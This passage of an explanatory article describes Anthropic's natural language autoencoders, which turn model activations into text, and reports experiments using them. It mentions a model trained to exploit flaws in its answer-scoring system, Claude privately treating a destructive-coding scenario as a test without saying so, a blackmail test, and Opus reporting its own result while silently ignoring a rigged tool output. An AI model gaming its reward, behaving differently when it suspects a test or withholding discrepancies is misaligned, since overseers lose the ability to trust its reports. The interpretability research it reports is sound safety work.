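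The researchers also tested whether the descriptions capture something that affects the model's behaviour. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it normally ended the second with "rabbit". The description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, edited related words, and ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They then moved the model's activation in the direction of the difference between the two outputs.

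This intervention worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" becoming the most common endings. The edit may only have made words like "mouse" more likely, but another experiment avoids this problem. In that experiment, the user asked for an odd number, the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones, and Opus almost always chose an even number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the descriptions made it choose odd numbers more often, and random changes to the activation had less effect. This is good evidence that the descriptions captured information about the reward, although the model's behaviour in this test was sensitive to small details of the prompt.

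Translations can also suggest explanations that nobody had thought of. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

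Anthropic also uses the method to look for signs that a model treats a situation as a test without saying so. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs in 16% of cases, although Claude never mentioned a test. The figure for ordinary conversations was below 1%. These percentages are only useful for comparisons, because the researchers counted a conversation if the description of any of 50 randomly chosen tokens referred to a test. In another test, about blackmail, the descriptions revealed suspicion less often than the model's written reasoning did, so the method misses some cases.

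In another experiment, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Without access to the training data, agents with a natural language autoencoder discovered this motive in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not what connected them.

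### Fluent descriptions can be wrong

The descriptions often contain false details. One description of the carrot couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. Another was for a passage about Korean historical records and named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were right more often than specific details, and that claims were more reliable if they recurred in the descriptions of nearby tokens. False details can be as clear and fluent as true ones, so the quality of the writing doesn't help to identify them.

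A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the text is true either. Deleting true claims usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but false claims on the right subject also helped. For example, naming the wrong king can still help the reconstructor identify which dynasty the passage is about. During training, the reconstructions improved while the rate of false claims stayed about the same.

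People can check the verbalizer's claims about the prompt by reading the prompt, but they can't check its claims about the model's plans or suspicions that way. The verbalizer is a capable language model and may add its own conclusions. For example, an activation might represent only a carrot and a rhyme, and the verbalizer could guess that a rabbit comes next. Simpler methods have less room for such guesses. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe preliminary work on the J++ lens, which uses a single linear map per layer to read out concepts as tokens. It can't produce a fluent story, but its output still needs filtering to remove spurious tokens.

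Descriptions can also leave out important information. An FVE of 0.7 means that 30% of the variance is missing, and training favours high-variance features, as it does in a sparse autoencoder. What is left out also depends on the layer. In the hidden-motive experiment, descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer included specific habits but not the scoring system behind them. The method can't show the geometry of representations, so it wouldn't reveal that the weekdays lie on a circle.

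In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus from fully explaining neural networks to research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Lindsey describes translating activations into text as tractable. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that do this, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

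For now, the translations are most useful for suggesting what to test. In one investigation, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers rigged the tool to return 492, but Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The translations suggested that it had computed the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. To check this, the researchers traced how sparse autoencoder features influenced the answer. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model processed the question, and it influenced the answer more than the feature for the tool's result did.
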